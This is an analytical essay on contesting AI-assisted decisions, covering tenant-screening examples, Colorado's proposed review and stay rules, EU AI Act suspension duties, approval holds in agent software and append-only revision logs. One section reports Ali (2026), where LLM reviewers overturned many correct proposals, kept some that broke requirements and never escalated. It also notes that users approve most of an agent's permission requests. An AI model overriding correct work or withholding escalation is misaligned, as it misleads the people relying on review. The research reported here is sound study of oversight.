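Suppose the landlord's tool starts every tenant at 0.9 and subtracts 0.1 for each violation. A tenant with three violations scores 0.6 and is refused, while a tenant with none scores 0.9 and is renewed. If a tenant recorded as having three violations proves there were none, the landlord has to renew the lease or doubt the model he has been relying on.

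However, correcting an error changes the recommendation only if the error is large enough. If the inquiry cleared her of only one violation, her corrected score is 0.7 and she still loses, but if it cleared her of two, her score is 0.8 and she wins. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people try corrected values in the model themselves, for a limited number of inputs, so she could find this out before spending a week gathering documents.

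### The tool lacked a fact

If the tool's field instead counts reported violations, whether or not anyone upheld them, three is the right number. The letter clearing the tenant is then what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, a fact outside the tool's inputs that changes the answer.

Of the 100 tenants with three reports, 60 would keep to the lease. If inquiries cleared 20 of the 100, and 18 of those 20 would keep to the lease, a cleared tenant's chance of doing so would be 0.9, well above the threshold. By renewing those 20 leases and refusing the other 80, the landlord would make two bad renewals and turn away 42 good tenants. That is 44 mistakes, compared with 60 if he refused all 100.

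The same letter can be a correction or a new fact, depending on what a database field means. The tenant can't tell which from a printout that reads "violations: 3", so she should ask for both a correction and a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that deciding on more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the proof holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a landlord renews a lease only if the tenant has at least a 75 per cent chance of keeping to it. Of his 200 tenants, 154 would do so. That is 77 per cent, so he renews them all and makes 46 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into 100 with an 80 per cent chance and 100 with a 74 per cent chance. He refuses the second hundred and makes 94 mistakes, 74 of them refusals of good tenants. The result can be repaired by weighting the mistakes. A threshold of 0.75 implies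 that a bad renewal is three times as bad as a wrong refusal, and with that weighting the total falls from 138 to 134. Considering all the evidence is still the right policy for the landlord, but a strict landlord may refuse more people as a result.

The landlord with thirty leases also has no table of cleared tenants, so the person appealing has to argue how much her evidence should count, and the reviewer has to judge. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation.

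### Where Huang and Grote differ

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they ask only for enough information to start a review. The borrower at 0.2 might have that much. One objection is that nearly every model errs somewhere, so almost anyone could start a review this way.

The two papers disagree mainly about discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. Learning that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and was largely irrelevant to the work. Being told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to show discrimination.

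Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections and acknowledge that a model trained on biased data can make epistemically correct decisions that discriminate. A reviewer who checked only their three grounds would confirm such a decision. Anyone turning their list into a review form should add a fourth ground for factors that the deployer is not allowed to use.

Finding a counterfactual that reveals discrimination can take many checks. An employer might reject someone for being a Black woman even though changing only her race, or only her sex, would have made no difference. Checking every combination of three such characteristics takes seven counterfactuals, even with one alternative for each, and ten characteristics take 1,023. A deployer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote would let the affected person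 question the model herself, with a case worker's help. They would cap the number of questions, because unlimited questions may let someone copy the model or infer other people's data.

The papers agree about wrong inputs. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Showing her the record would reveal the mistake at once, but a counterfactual about another factor would not.

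Their best example of why explanations help is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. His diagnosis defeats the prediction, so in the other paper's terms it is overruling evidence. But he probably wouldn't think to mention it unless someone told him that his diet had counted against him. Explanations seem most useful for showing people which document to send.

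### The reviewer's choice in Colorado

The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, so it instructs the reviewer to start with the person's request and choose a kind of check that could change it.

| What the reviewer finds | What the reviewer does | The department's example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may have malfunctioned | Corrects it and runs the decision again | A tenant with a clean, accurate record whom the tool rates as unlikely to pay |
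| The tool lacked important information, weighed the wrong factors, or met an unusual case | Weighs the person's evidence | A tenant whose file omits that an inquiry cleared her |
| The tool worked as intended | Confirms the decision | A shopper whose credit score is too low for a store card |

The rule describes only the first two kinds of review, and the third comes from the store-card example. A reviewer who finds a malfunction that the deployer can't fix has to decide the case from scratch, using the evidence.

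The third row needs care because a tool can work as intended and still be wrong. The toy lender's model follows its formula when it refuses people above 0.75. Confirming is reasonable for the store card because the shop had a fixed cut-off and the shopper was below it. If she had written that an identity thief ran up the debts behind her score, the same audit would find nothing wrong, because it wouldn't check whether the debts were hers. The reviewer should treat her claim as a missing fact.

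The department doesn't explain what happens to the tenant with the clean record if the audit finds no fault. If the reviewer followed the store-card example, they would confirm the result, and nobody would consider her two years of paying rent in full and on time. It would be better to treat such an odd result as a sign that the tool weighed the wrong factors, and move her to the second row.

Deployers will be tempted to put everyone in the third row because it is the cheapest. The proposal offers some protection, since the deployer's reply must state which type of review it did. A tenant who sent a letter and is told that the system was functioning properly can see that the reviewer did the wrong type. These types come from the August proposal, so a deployer should check the adopted text before building a form around them.

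In the lease case, the tenant sends her clearance letter with the request. The reviewer calls the office that held the inquiry to confirm that the letter is genuine and covers every violation listed. He doesn't audit the tool, because even a perfectly working one wouldn't have a record of the clearance. The remaining evidence is a record of rent paid on time, so he overrides the refusal. If he does this before 31 March, she keeps the flat. If he does it on 1 June, when another family is living there, she gets a corrected file and perhaps the next vacancy. The landlord may still be liable, because the department adds that a proper review doesn't excuse an original decision that broke some other law.

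### Who has to prove what

The tenant's letter settled the matter, but she might not have had one. The August proposal lets a deployer ask for documents if it needs them to judge whether a correction is accurate, as long as the deployer explains why. However, if the deployer didn't get the disputed information from her and has no documents supporting it, her word that it is wrong is enough.

If the landlord took the violations from a former manager's spreadsheet and has no evidence to support it, she only has to deny them. If he has signed inspection reports, she needs the letter. This puts the burden on whoever could have kept the evidence, and gives deployers a reason to keep it. The exception could fail if a landlord may count a screening company's report as his own documentation, since every purchased record comes with some kind of report.

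The exception doesn't help her with opinions, which she has no right to correct. She can deny "late with rent in May", but "difficult tenant" is probably an opinion, and she would have to challenge it in the review.

The deployer has to justify refusing a review, but once a review is under way, it is mostly up to the affected person to point to the error. The August proposal requires the reviewer to consider whether that person's evidence changes the outcome, but sets no standard of proof.

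Without a standard, a deployer could quietly require more certainty to reverse a refusal than to approve someone in the first place. Suppose the landlord normally renews above 0.75 but reverses refusals only above 0.9. A tenant whose true figure is 0.85 would lose her flat because her file was initially incomplete, even though she met the normal threshold for renewal. The reviewer should use the threshold that applied to the original decision.

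### When new evidence comes too late

New evidence can also count against the person, who can't rely on an approval if the deployer can always reopen it. Under a 2025 CMS rule, CMS-4208-F, for example, a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved an inpatient hospital admission can't use clinical information obtained afterwards to reopen the approval, except in cases of fraud or obvious error.

Suppose a patient arrives on Monday night with chest pain. The doctor expects her to need several days of care, and the plan approves the admission. Tests on Tuesday rule out a heart attack, and she goes home early. The rule prevents the plan from later deciding that she never needed to be an inpatient and paying less. The approval was correct on the facts available on Monday, when nobody could have known the test results. The exceptions would apply if the hospital had falsified the Monday chart or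 the plan had approved the wrong patient.

Letting an approval stand despite new evidence departs from the principle that a decision should always reflect all the evidence, but people act on approvals. A hospital that has already provided a bed would hesitate to admit the next patient if payment could be withdrawn. People rely much less on refusals, so it makes sense that a patient who appeals one can still send in new records. Colorado similarly grants review rights only after an adverse outcome.

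### AI reviewers that need evidence to overrule

CMS's rule lets the plan reexamine an approval but limits what it can undo. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a similar limit on AI reviewers. Given seven options, a language model had to propose the best one that met a binding requirement, such as staying within a budget. A second call to the same model reviewed the proposal.

Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whatever the reviewer's reasons. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer's record showed that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it. A program checked the record against the task data, so the reviewer's assertion alone didn't count.

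The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and two kinds of task: choosing a policy for a group with conflicting preferences, and choosing a portfolio of public projects. The gate can't spoil a correct proposal, and it can't improve one that meets the requirement but isn't the best. The experiments measured how much each of these matters, with 96 cases per cell:

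| Task | Model | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override | Improvements blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policy | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

Where the proposal broke the requirement, the gate cost almost nothing. It blocked two of Qwen's repairs on the portfolio task and none elsewhere.

The gate does clearly better on policy tasks. On portfolios, the result depends on how often the original proposal is right. Among proposals that meet the requirement, the gate does better for Qwen only if more than about 46 per cent are already the best choice, and for Mistral only if more than 68 per cent are. A deployer would need to know that share for its own cases. It is probably lower among appealed decisions than among all decisions, since people with good grounds are more likely to appeal.

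When the models made their own policy proposals, broad review by Qwen fixed two of the 96 and spoiled seven. With the gate, Qwen fixed one and spoiled none. Broad review by Mistral fixed six and spoiled four. With the gate, Mistral fixed none and spoiled none.

Ali also tried changing the form instead of the rule, letting the reviewer choose to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated a single case. A deployer that adds an "escalate" button to a review tool therefore shouldn't assume the model will use it.

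Both models are far weaker than the best ones now available, the tasks were artificial, and no people took part, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a real appeal. The trade-off should still hold because it follows from the rule. A gate makes the first decision harder to change, which helps someone who was approved but hurts someone who was wrongly refused and can't document the error.

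Ali suggests, but does not test, letting an AI reviewer act alone on violations that a program can verify and sending everything else to a person or another process. In appeals, a program could verify input errors, such as a misread payslip that pushed an applicant below an income limit. Colorado's ban on automated reviews would stop an AI from acting alone even on those errors, though a tool might still be allowed to flag them for the human reviewer to read first.

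## Pausing a recommendation while it is reviewed

Even if a reviewer does his job and calls the inquiry office to confirm a tenant's letter, she will lose the flat if her lease runs out while he waits for a call back. To prevent this, the landlord can hold the tool's advice before anyone acts on it, pause the refusal during the review, or suspend the tool altogether.

| | Hold | Stay | Suspension |
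|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | One recommendation, before a decision | The effect of one decision | All use of the tool |
| Who can start it | The professional user, or a rule in the software | The deployer or a court. In some benefit schemes, the affected person, by appealing in time | The deployer, the developer or a regulator |
| Meanwhile | Nobody decides the case | The person keeps what she had | People decide new cases, or the cases wait |
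| How long | Minutes to days | Usually until the review is answered | Until someone fixes the fault, or for a fixed term |
| How it ends | Someone approves, edits or rejects the advice | The decision takes effect or the reviewer reverses it | The deployer restarts, replaces or scraps the tool |

The tool and each decision based on its advice must be paused separately. If the landlord suspends the tool in March because its data lack clearances for every tenant, the refusal he has already sent still takes effect on 31 March unless he stays it too. Michigan's staff were still reversing old fraud findings long after the agency had stopped issuing automatic ones. If the landlord stays only one tenant's refusal, the tool can still give the same bad advice about her neighbour.

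A hold does the least harm because nobody has relied on the recommendation yet, but it can last too long. If the employee doesn't review the file before the lease lapses, the tenant loses her home without anyone having refused her, and the landlord may argue that he made no decision for her to appeal. So a hold needs an end date that falls before the delay starts to harm her.

### Colorado's stay "where possible"

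The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal would have required a deployer to pause an adverse outcome during a human review, and while correcting wrong personal data that the tool had considered. Both duties applied only "where possible", which the proposal didn't define. For example, a landlord can let a tenant stay past the end of a lease if the flat is still free. If he has signed a lease with another family, he will say that a pause is impossible. If that reading is accepted, the rule rewards him for reletting quickly. A regulator could avoid this by ignoring any obstacle that the deployer created after receiving the request for review or correction.

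Under that proposal, the tenant should have asked for a review on the day the notice arrived, before she knew what was wrong, because the request starts the stay. If she had asked on 3 March, the answer would have been due on 17 April, the same day her data was due. The stay could end just as she learned about the missing clearance. She would then have to ask for a correction and rely on the other stay.

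Financial firms objected to both. SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) argues that the act lets people request review and correction but doesn't require a deployer to suspend the decision in the meantime. The department may only "clarify and implement" the act, so in SIFMA's view the stays would create a new duty. SIFMA asked the department to drop or narrow the stays, and to name a legal basis or return to the legislature if it wanted more protection.

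The objection has some force, since the legislature could have added a stay in one sentence. The best answer is that the act promises reconsideration, and reconsidering a refused lease after someone else has moved in does little to fulfill that promise. This argument works badly for a credit card, because getting the card six weeks late is nearly as good as getting it on time. A stay limited to outcomes that a later reversal can't undo would have been easier to defend, and the proposal already described such outcomes in its presumption about severe and irreversible denials of basic needs.

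At least part of the idea remained in October. The National Law Review reports that the interim draft would still have paused the outcome, where possible, while the deployer corrected the data. In her comment on that draft, which Contestability summarises, Thornhill asked for "protection against avoidable harm while review is pending", so she evidently thought the draft didn't provide enough.

It is uncertain whether the rules adopted on 19 November include either stay. The National Law Review's account covers notices, correction, human review and record-keeping, but doesn't mention a stay. The article is short, but its readers are loan servicers and debt collectors, who would care a great deal about one. One of the department's August examples was a bank telling a customer that her card debt would go to collections on a stated date, which is the sort of step a stay would stop. The omission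 makes it somewhat more likely that the stays were dropped. A deployer would need to check both the correction and review provisions of the adopted text, because the department could have kept one stay and dropped the other.

Even a surviving stay would have little behind it at first, since the court order in the xAI case is still holding up enforcement.

### Benefits that continue during an appeal

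American benefit programmes faced the question of whether to pause a decision during review long before AI advisory tools did. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a welfare recipient a hearing before it ends her payments, because a mistaken cut could leave her with nothing to live on while she appealed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require the same for disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need and are usually decided on written medical evidence. Congress later let people keep those payments during an appeal.

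Federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, normally require a state to give at least ten days' notice before it cuts a service. If the patient asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the service continues until the hearing decision, unless the only dispute is about the law or policy itself. Food assistance follows much the same rules, but benefits continue only until the end of the period for which the agency had already approved the household. When the Social Security Administration finds that someone is no longer disabled, that person has ten days from receiving the notice to ask for payments to continue.

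Under all of these schemes, a person who asks in time gets a pause, without a test of whether a pause is possible or whether she is likely to win. Grant Bauserman, who protested in time in Michigan and still had his tax refund taken, would have been much better off under such a rule.

The period for asking to keep a service during an appeal is short and easy to confuse with the appeal window. A Medicaid patient may have up to 90 days to request a hearing, but if she asks on day 30, her home care has probably already stopped. If she keeps the service and loses, the state may try to recover its cost, and a household that loses a food assistance appeal must repay the extra benefits. A patient with a good case but no savings might sensibly let the care stop rather than risk a debt of several thousand dollars. Social Security handles this better because it can waive repayment for someone who appealed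 in good faith.

### When a stay does more harm than good

A judge asked to freeze a dispute until trial has the same problem as the landlord, since nobody yet knows who is right. Judge Richard Posner wrote the usual considerations as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a case about whether a maker of surgical staplers had to keep supplying its distributor until the trial. The court should order the pause only if

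P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the person asking for the pause will win in the end. Hp is the harm she suffers if the court refuses the pause and she turns out to be right. Hd is the harm to the other side if the court grants it and she turns out to be wrong. Each side of the formula is the expected cost of one kind of mistake. Only harm that the final ruling can't repair counts, so unpaid rent that a tenant could easily make up later would drop out. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which a pause is worthwhile:

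P > Hd / (Hp + Hd).

Suppose the tenant has a 60 per cent chance of winning her review, and losing the flat would cost her $3,000. She could recover hardly any of that, because Colorado's act gives her no right to sue. Keeping her for six more weeks would cost the landlord $800 if she lost. The expected harm is $1,800 without a pause and $320 with one, so the landlord should pause the refusal. Pausing is the better choice whenever her chance of winning is above about 21 per cent.

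If he has already promised the flat to another family, a stay might cost $4,000 in hotel bills and broken promises. The comparison is then $1,800 against $1,600, and she needs a 57 per cent chance to justify it. A stay is much easier to justify early than in the last week.

Suppose a fatigue-monitoring tool rates a bus driver as likely to fall asleep at the wheel, and he appeals after the company takes him off the road. Staying the decision would let him drive during the review. Say he also has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and six weeks off the road would cost him $6,000. If the tool is right, there might be a 2 per cent chance of a crash costing $5 million, which is an expected harm of $100,000. (Most of that falls on passengers, but courts also weigh the public interest.) Weighted by the odds of the appeal, the expected harm is $3,600 from keeping him off the road and $40,000 from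 letting him drive. He would need to be more than 94 per cent likely to win for a stay to make sense. Giving him paid work at the depot during the review is better than either choice, because it brings Hp close to zero.

Read literally, "where possible" gives the wrong result in this case, because it is possible to let him drive. A rule on stays needs an exception for danger to other people.

Judge Luther Swygert dissented in the 1986 case, objecting that the formula tried to reduce a flexible judgement to mathematics. Since *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court has required anyone seeking such an order to show that irreparable harm is likely. A more practical problem for appeals against advisory tools is that the landlord would estimate P just after deciding that she is wrong. Dollar figures also understate what $3,000 means to someone without savings. Medicaid's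 automatic rule avoids both problems by settling the answer in advance for a type of case in which Hp is nearly always large. It will sometimes continue a service that should have stopped, at the state's expense.

### Refused applicants

A stay preserves whatever the person had before the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, an adverse outcome in Colorado can be a denial, a termination, a revocation, a material reduction or materially worse terms. If a deployer cuts an energy subsidy or ends a scholarship, a stay keeps the payments going, but it does not help a refused applicant, who had no benefit to preserve.

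The department's August proposal gives the example of an employer that uses a tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If one of the other 77 asks for a review and the employer stays her rejection, she is an applicant again but still has no interview. A stay would help her only if the employer stopped hiring until the review was over, which would make the ten wait. Even if the tool was wrong about her, an interview would give her perhaps a one in eleven chance of the job, so Hp is small and the harm from freezing the vacancy will usually outweigh it. The employer could instead interview her as an eleventh candidate, which takes an hour and gives her nearly everything she could win from the review.

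Giving a refused applicant provisional access during the review isn't really a pause, because she gets something she didn't have before. Courts are likewise more reluctant to order a new benefit than to preserve an existing one. In some cases provisional access amounts to granting the request outright, as when a shop extends credit to a refused applicant by lending her a store card during the review.

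A tenant whose lease is ending falls between these two cases. The landlord can argue that he is taking nothing away, since the lease would have expired on 31 March anyway. But the tenant already lives there, and the department's lease example treats non-renewal as a denial of housing. Pausing the non-renewal means extending the lease by a few weeks at the old rent.

### Suspending the whole tool

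Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. When a scoring tool halts, it leaves cases undecided. The halt is safe only if those cases go to a person and aren't automatically refused after a time limit.

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it, even according to the instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the developer or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is well short of proof, and a handful of similar complaints could meet the threshold. An affected person can't trigger the suspension herself. Article 26 doesn't specify how the suspension ends, so the deployer presumably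 decides when the risk has gone, unless the authority has stepped in. Under Article 79, the authority can order the system corrected, withdrawn or recalled, normally within 15 working days at most. As with the other high-risk duties, none of this applies before December 2027.

Neither article gives an individual a stay. Colorado's August proposal had the opposite gap. In its example of a malfunctioning tool, the deployer corrects the tool and decides the one tenant's case again, but the example doesn't have the deployer stop using it on other tenants in the meantime. A landlord who discovers that the data omit every clearance should at least stop using the violations field, which may be enough without switching off the tool.

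Regulators sometimes suspend a tool's use for a fixed term. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters and staff acted on the alerts.

A deployer can suspend a tool only if somebody can do the work without it. A lender that has let go of everyone who knows how to assess an application by hand will be reluctant to suspend a doubtful tool, so it is worth deciding a few cases manually every month to maintain the skill.

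### How software holds a step for approval

Developers now build holds into the software. According to the documentation for LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain for building AI agents, a program runs until it reaches a step that needs approval, such as sending the refusal letter. It saves its state, including the file, the score and the draft letter, in a database under an identifier, shows the proposed step to a person, and stops. LangChain's approval component lets that person approve, edit or reject the step. The program then loads the saved state and continues. OpenAI's Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, does much the same.

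A paused program can repeat actions or use outdated data when it resumes. LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its beginning, so if the program emailed the tenant before it asked for approval, she may get the email twice. If her clearance reaches the landlord on the fifth day and the employee approves on the ninth, the program will act on a file that still shows three violations unless the developer has made it reload the data first.

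Requests can also expire without anyone seeing them. In Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool, a run lasts at most 30 days, after which pending approvals time out. Colorado allows 45 days for a human review, so if a landlord used one such request to hold a refusal, the hold could lapse two weeks before the review period ended. What happens next depends on how the workflow was configured. If a timeout counts as consent, the refusal goes out and the log shows a completed approval step. In most cases, the safer setting lets the person keep what she has and alerts a named colleague well before the deadline, but for the bus driver it should keep him off the road.

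The most common failure is probably that reviewers approve out of habit. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Hospitals have had the same problem for decades with software that interrupts prescribing to warn of a danger. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of these warnings.

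A drop in acceptance as interruptions accumulate is better evidence of carelessness than high rates alone. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, found that clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. A deployer that holds every recommendation for approval may therefore get less checking than one that holds only the adverse ones.

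Making a hold harder to click through changes behaviour. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of this with 1,981 clinicians. The alert all but blocked doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause bleeding. Doctors who met the block dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the block also delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A hold this strict needs a quick override for urgent cases, with a second person checking afterwards whether the case was urgent.

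## Recording and showing status and revision history

A revision history is a dated record of every version of a recommendation and every action taken on it. If people write it as the case goes along, whoever checks an urgent override the next day can see what the doctor saw at the time, and a landlord handling a tenant's complaint can see which score the employee acted on. Running the tool again won't establish this, because someone may have corrected the tenant's file or the developer may have updated the tool since then.

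### Nine statuses and the moves between them

A status is a word or two describing where a case stands. A recommendation is *issued* once the tool has produced it. It becomes *accepted*, *modified* or *refused* when the professional user follows, changes or rejects it. The resulting decision is *under appeal* once the affected person appeals it, and the case is *paused* during a hold or a stay. The decision is *upheld* or *overturned* once the reviewer has ruled on it. A recommendation is *superseded* when a newer one replaces it.

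| From | To | Who makes the move | What the entry must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Issued | The tool, when someone runs it | Output, input data, tool version, settings, time |
| Issued | Accepted, modified or refused | The professional user | The decision, its effective date, what else the user looked at, any change to the data |
| Issued | Paused | The professional user, or a rule in the software | Reason and end date |
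| Accepted, modified or refused | Under appeal | The affected person, by filing | Date received, what she disputes, her documents |
| Under appeal | Under appeal and paused | The deployer or a court | Start and end of the stay |
| Paused | The status before the pause | Whoever paused it, or the end date | Who or what ended the pause |
| Under appeal | Upheld or overturned | The reviewer | Evidence considered, reasons, any new decision |
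| Under appeal | The status before the appeal | The affected person, by withdrawing, or the deployer, by declining to review | The withdrawal, or the grounds for declining |
| Upheld | Under appeal | The affected person, or a rule that forwards the file | Where the file went and when |
| Any recommendation | Superseded | The user or reviewer, by rerunning the tool | Link to the new recommendation, and the reason |

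The software should block every other move. An employee, for instance, can't mark his own refusal as upheld.

A case needs separate statuses for the recommendation and the decision. If the landlord reruns the tool and it recommends renewal, the new recommendation supersedes the old one, but his refusal to renew stands until a person reverses it. Software with a single status field would show "superseded", and staff might assume that somebody had dealt with the lease.

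When a deployer declines to review a decision, the decision returns to its earlier status because no one has reviewed it. Marking it "upheld" would make the deployer's original decisions look better than they were. The entry should include the evidence that Colorado requires of a deployer that declines.

### What each entry links to

The safest record is append-only, meaning that staff can add entries but not edit or delete them. An employee who typed the wrong date adds a second entry that corrects the first. Software can make tampering detectable by storing a fingerprint with each entry, a short code computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

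h_n = H(e_n, h_{n−1}).

Here e_n is the nth entry, and H is a function whose result changes completely if a single character of the entry does. Anyone who alters the third entry has to recompute every later fingerprint. A landlord who controls the whole log could do that, so somebody else should hold one of the codes. He could print the latest one on the tenant's letter. (Fingerprints don't help if the original entry was false.)

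Each decision needs a link to the exact recommendation behind it, and each recommendation needs links to the tool version and a saved copy of its input data. If the entry links to the tenant's live file instead and someone later corrects that file, the history will show zero violations beside a score of 0.6, as though the tool had malfunctioned. The version number may not be enough, because the landlord chose the threshold of 0.75 himself, and a tool built on a language model also depends on its written instructions and on settings that can make its answers vary between runs.

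Colorado's adopted rules give employers a reason to record more than the word "accepted" when a manager follows an AI recommendation. Staney describes an example in the rules in which a hiring manager interviews every candidate, looks at their work samples and also sees their AI scores. With evidence of that review, the manager can probably rebut the presumption that the scores influenced the decision. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list can't. If both managers' logs contain only "accepted", they don't show which manager reviewed the candidates.

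When the tool issues a corrected recommendation, the old one should stay in the record, marked as superseded and linked to its replacement. Erasing it would remove the tenant's proof that the landlord relied on false data, and the employee's proof that the file he read listed three violations. Michigan's staff could reverse fraud findings years later only because the agency still had the cases.

### When the tool changes before the appeal

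In the university admissions experiment, routine retraining with one more year of data changed most applicants' scores. A rerun during an appeal may therefore give a new answer for reasons unrelated to the appeal.

Suppose version 4.1 of the landlord's tool starts at 0.9 and subtracts 0.1 for each violation, as before. Version 4.2, released while the tenant's review is pending, subtracts 0.04 for each. The threshold is still 0.75.

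| | File with three false violations | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1 | 0.60, refuse | 0.90, renew |
| Version 4.2 | 0.78, renew | 0.90, renew |

If the reviewer reruns the uncorrected file on version 4.2, the tenant passes. She keeps her flat, but nobody has discovered the false violations, and her next landlord may see them. An update can also work against her. If version 4.2 had kept the old penalty and subtracted another 0.2 from anyone without a guarantor, her corrected file would score 0.7, and the landlord could tell her that the violations had made no difference.

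The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal requires a deployer that reconsiders a case to repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data, but it doesn't specify which version of the tool to use. The reviewer should start with the version that produced the original recommendation, because only that comparison isolates the effect of the error. If the old version approves a tenant on correct data, her appeal should succeed, even if the new version rejects her. If the old version rejects her and the new one approves her, the reviewer should find out why the developer changed the tool, since the update may have fixed the fault she complained about. A deployer with a good reason to apply the new version against someone, such as a bus company whose old version failed to detect tired drivers, can make a new decision with a new notice and a new right to appeal.

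All this requires keeping old versions of a system in working order. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend that US government systems be able to reproduce any decision when it is challenged, so that the same inputs give the same outputs. Agencies would need version control and thorough records, including their models' parameters. After any non-trivial change to a system, they would also have to retest whether people can effectively contest its results.

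Landlords can't keep old versions of the model themselves because the developer holds it, and a developer that provides it over the internet may retire it. Landlords can ask for a contract that keeps each version available for as long as tenants can contest its results. Without such a contract, they have the stored score and its main factors, and the reviewer has to decide the case on the evidence.

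### What the law requires people to keep

Colorado's August proposal lists six items that a deployer must record for each human review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including whatever the affected person sent
- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
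- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification for doing so

The National Law Review's account of the adopted rules mentions documentation only for deployers that decline a review, so a deployer should check whether those rules still include all six items.

The list covers evidence "available" to a reviewer, which includes evidence he never opened, so a deployer could satisfy it without keeping the records Thornhill wants of what reviewers considered. None of its six items covers the tool's version, although the same proposal required the landlord to give the tenant the version number.

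According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version of the bill, developers and deployers must keep records showing their compliance for at least three years, and developers must notify deployers of material updates. An investigator would depend heavily on these records because, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out, the act omits the 2024 law's mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Because there is no deadline for requesting a review, a tenant who asks in the fourth year may find that the landlord has lawfully deleted the records.

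Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match. A recruitment system could therefore keep a complete technical log that doesn't record whether the recruiter followed its score.

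Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is short for a job applicant who learns about the score in month five and reaches a data protection authority in month seven. Since the period has to suit the purpose, an employer or a bank would be wise to keep its logs for as long as people can sue.

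### How hospitals amend a record

Medicine has long corrected records without erasing them. In a paper chart, a nurse draws a single line through the mistake, leaving it legible, and dates and signs the correction. The HIPAA privacy rule gives a hospital 60 days to act on a patient's request for an amendment, with one possible 30-day extension. A hospital that agrees must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone it knows has the old information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. If the hospital refuses, the patient can file a statement of disagreement, which the hospital includes with later disclosures of the disputed record.

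Colorado's August proposal required only that a deployer correct the data "in its existing systems." A landlord could comply by replacing an incorrect three with a zero. That would leave no record of the error, and the landlord wouldn't have to notify others who had the old number.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such histories. PROV has three basic categories, connected by standard relations: entities (a file or a score), activities (a scoring run or a review) and agents (a person, an organisation or a program). In the lease case, the scoring run *used* the tenant's file and *generated* the first recommendation, and the second recommendation is a *revision of* the first. A shared format lets a screening company and a landlord exchange histories without retyping them.

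PROV doesn't define statuses or restrict how a case moves between them, so a valid PROV file could describe an employee reviewing his own refusal. Medical practice has less structure but much clearer duties about whom to tell. A large lender needs both the structure and the duties. A landlord with thirty leases can manage with a dated spreadsheet, as long as he adds new rows and never overwrites old ones.

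### What each person should see

The professional user needs to see the recommendation's current status at the top of the screen, above the score. If a newer recommendation exists, the software should open it and link to the old one.

Users also need to know when the tool itself has changed. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that updating a model to be more accurate can make the person and model less accurate as a team. This happens when the new version makes mistakes in cases where the user had learned to trust the old one. A notice that only announces better accuracy could make this worse. Telling users which kinds of cases now get different answers would help more.

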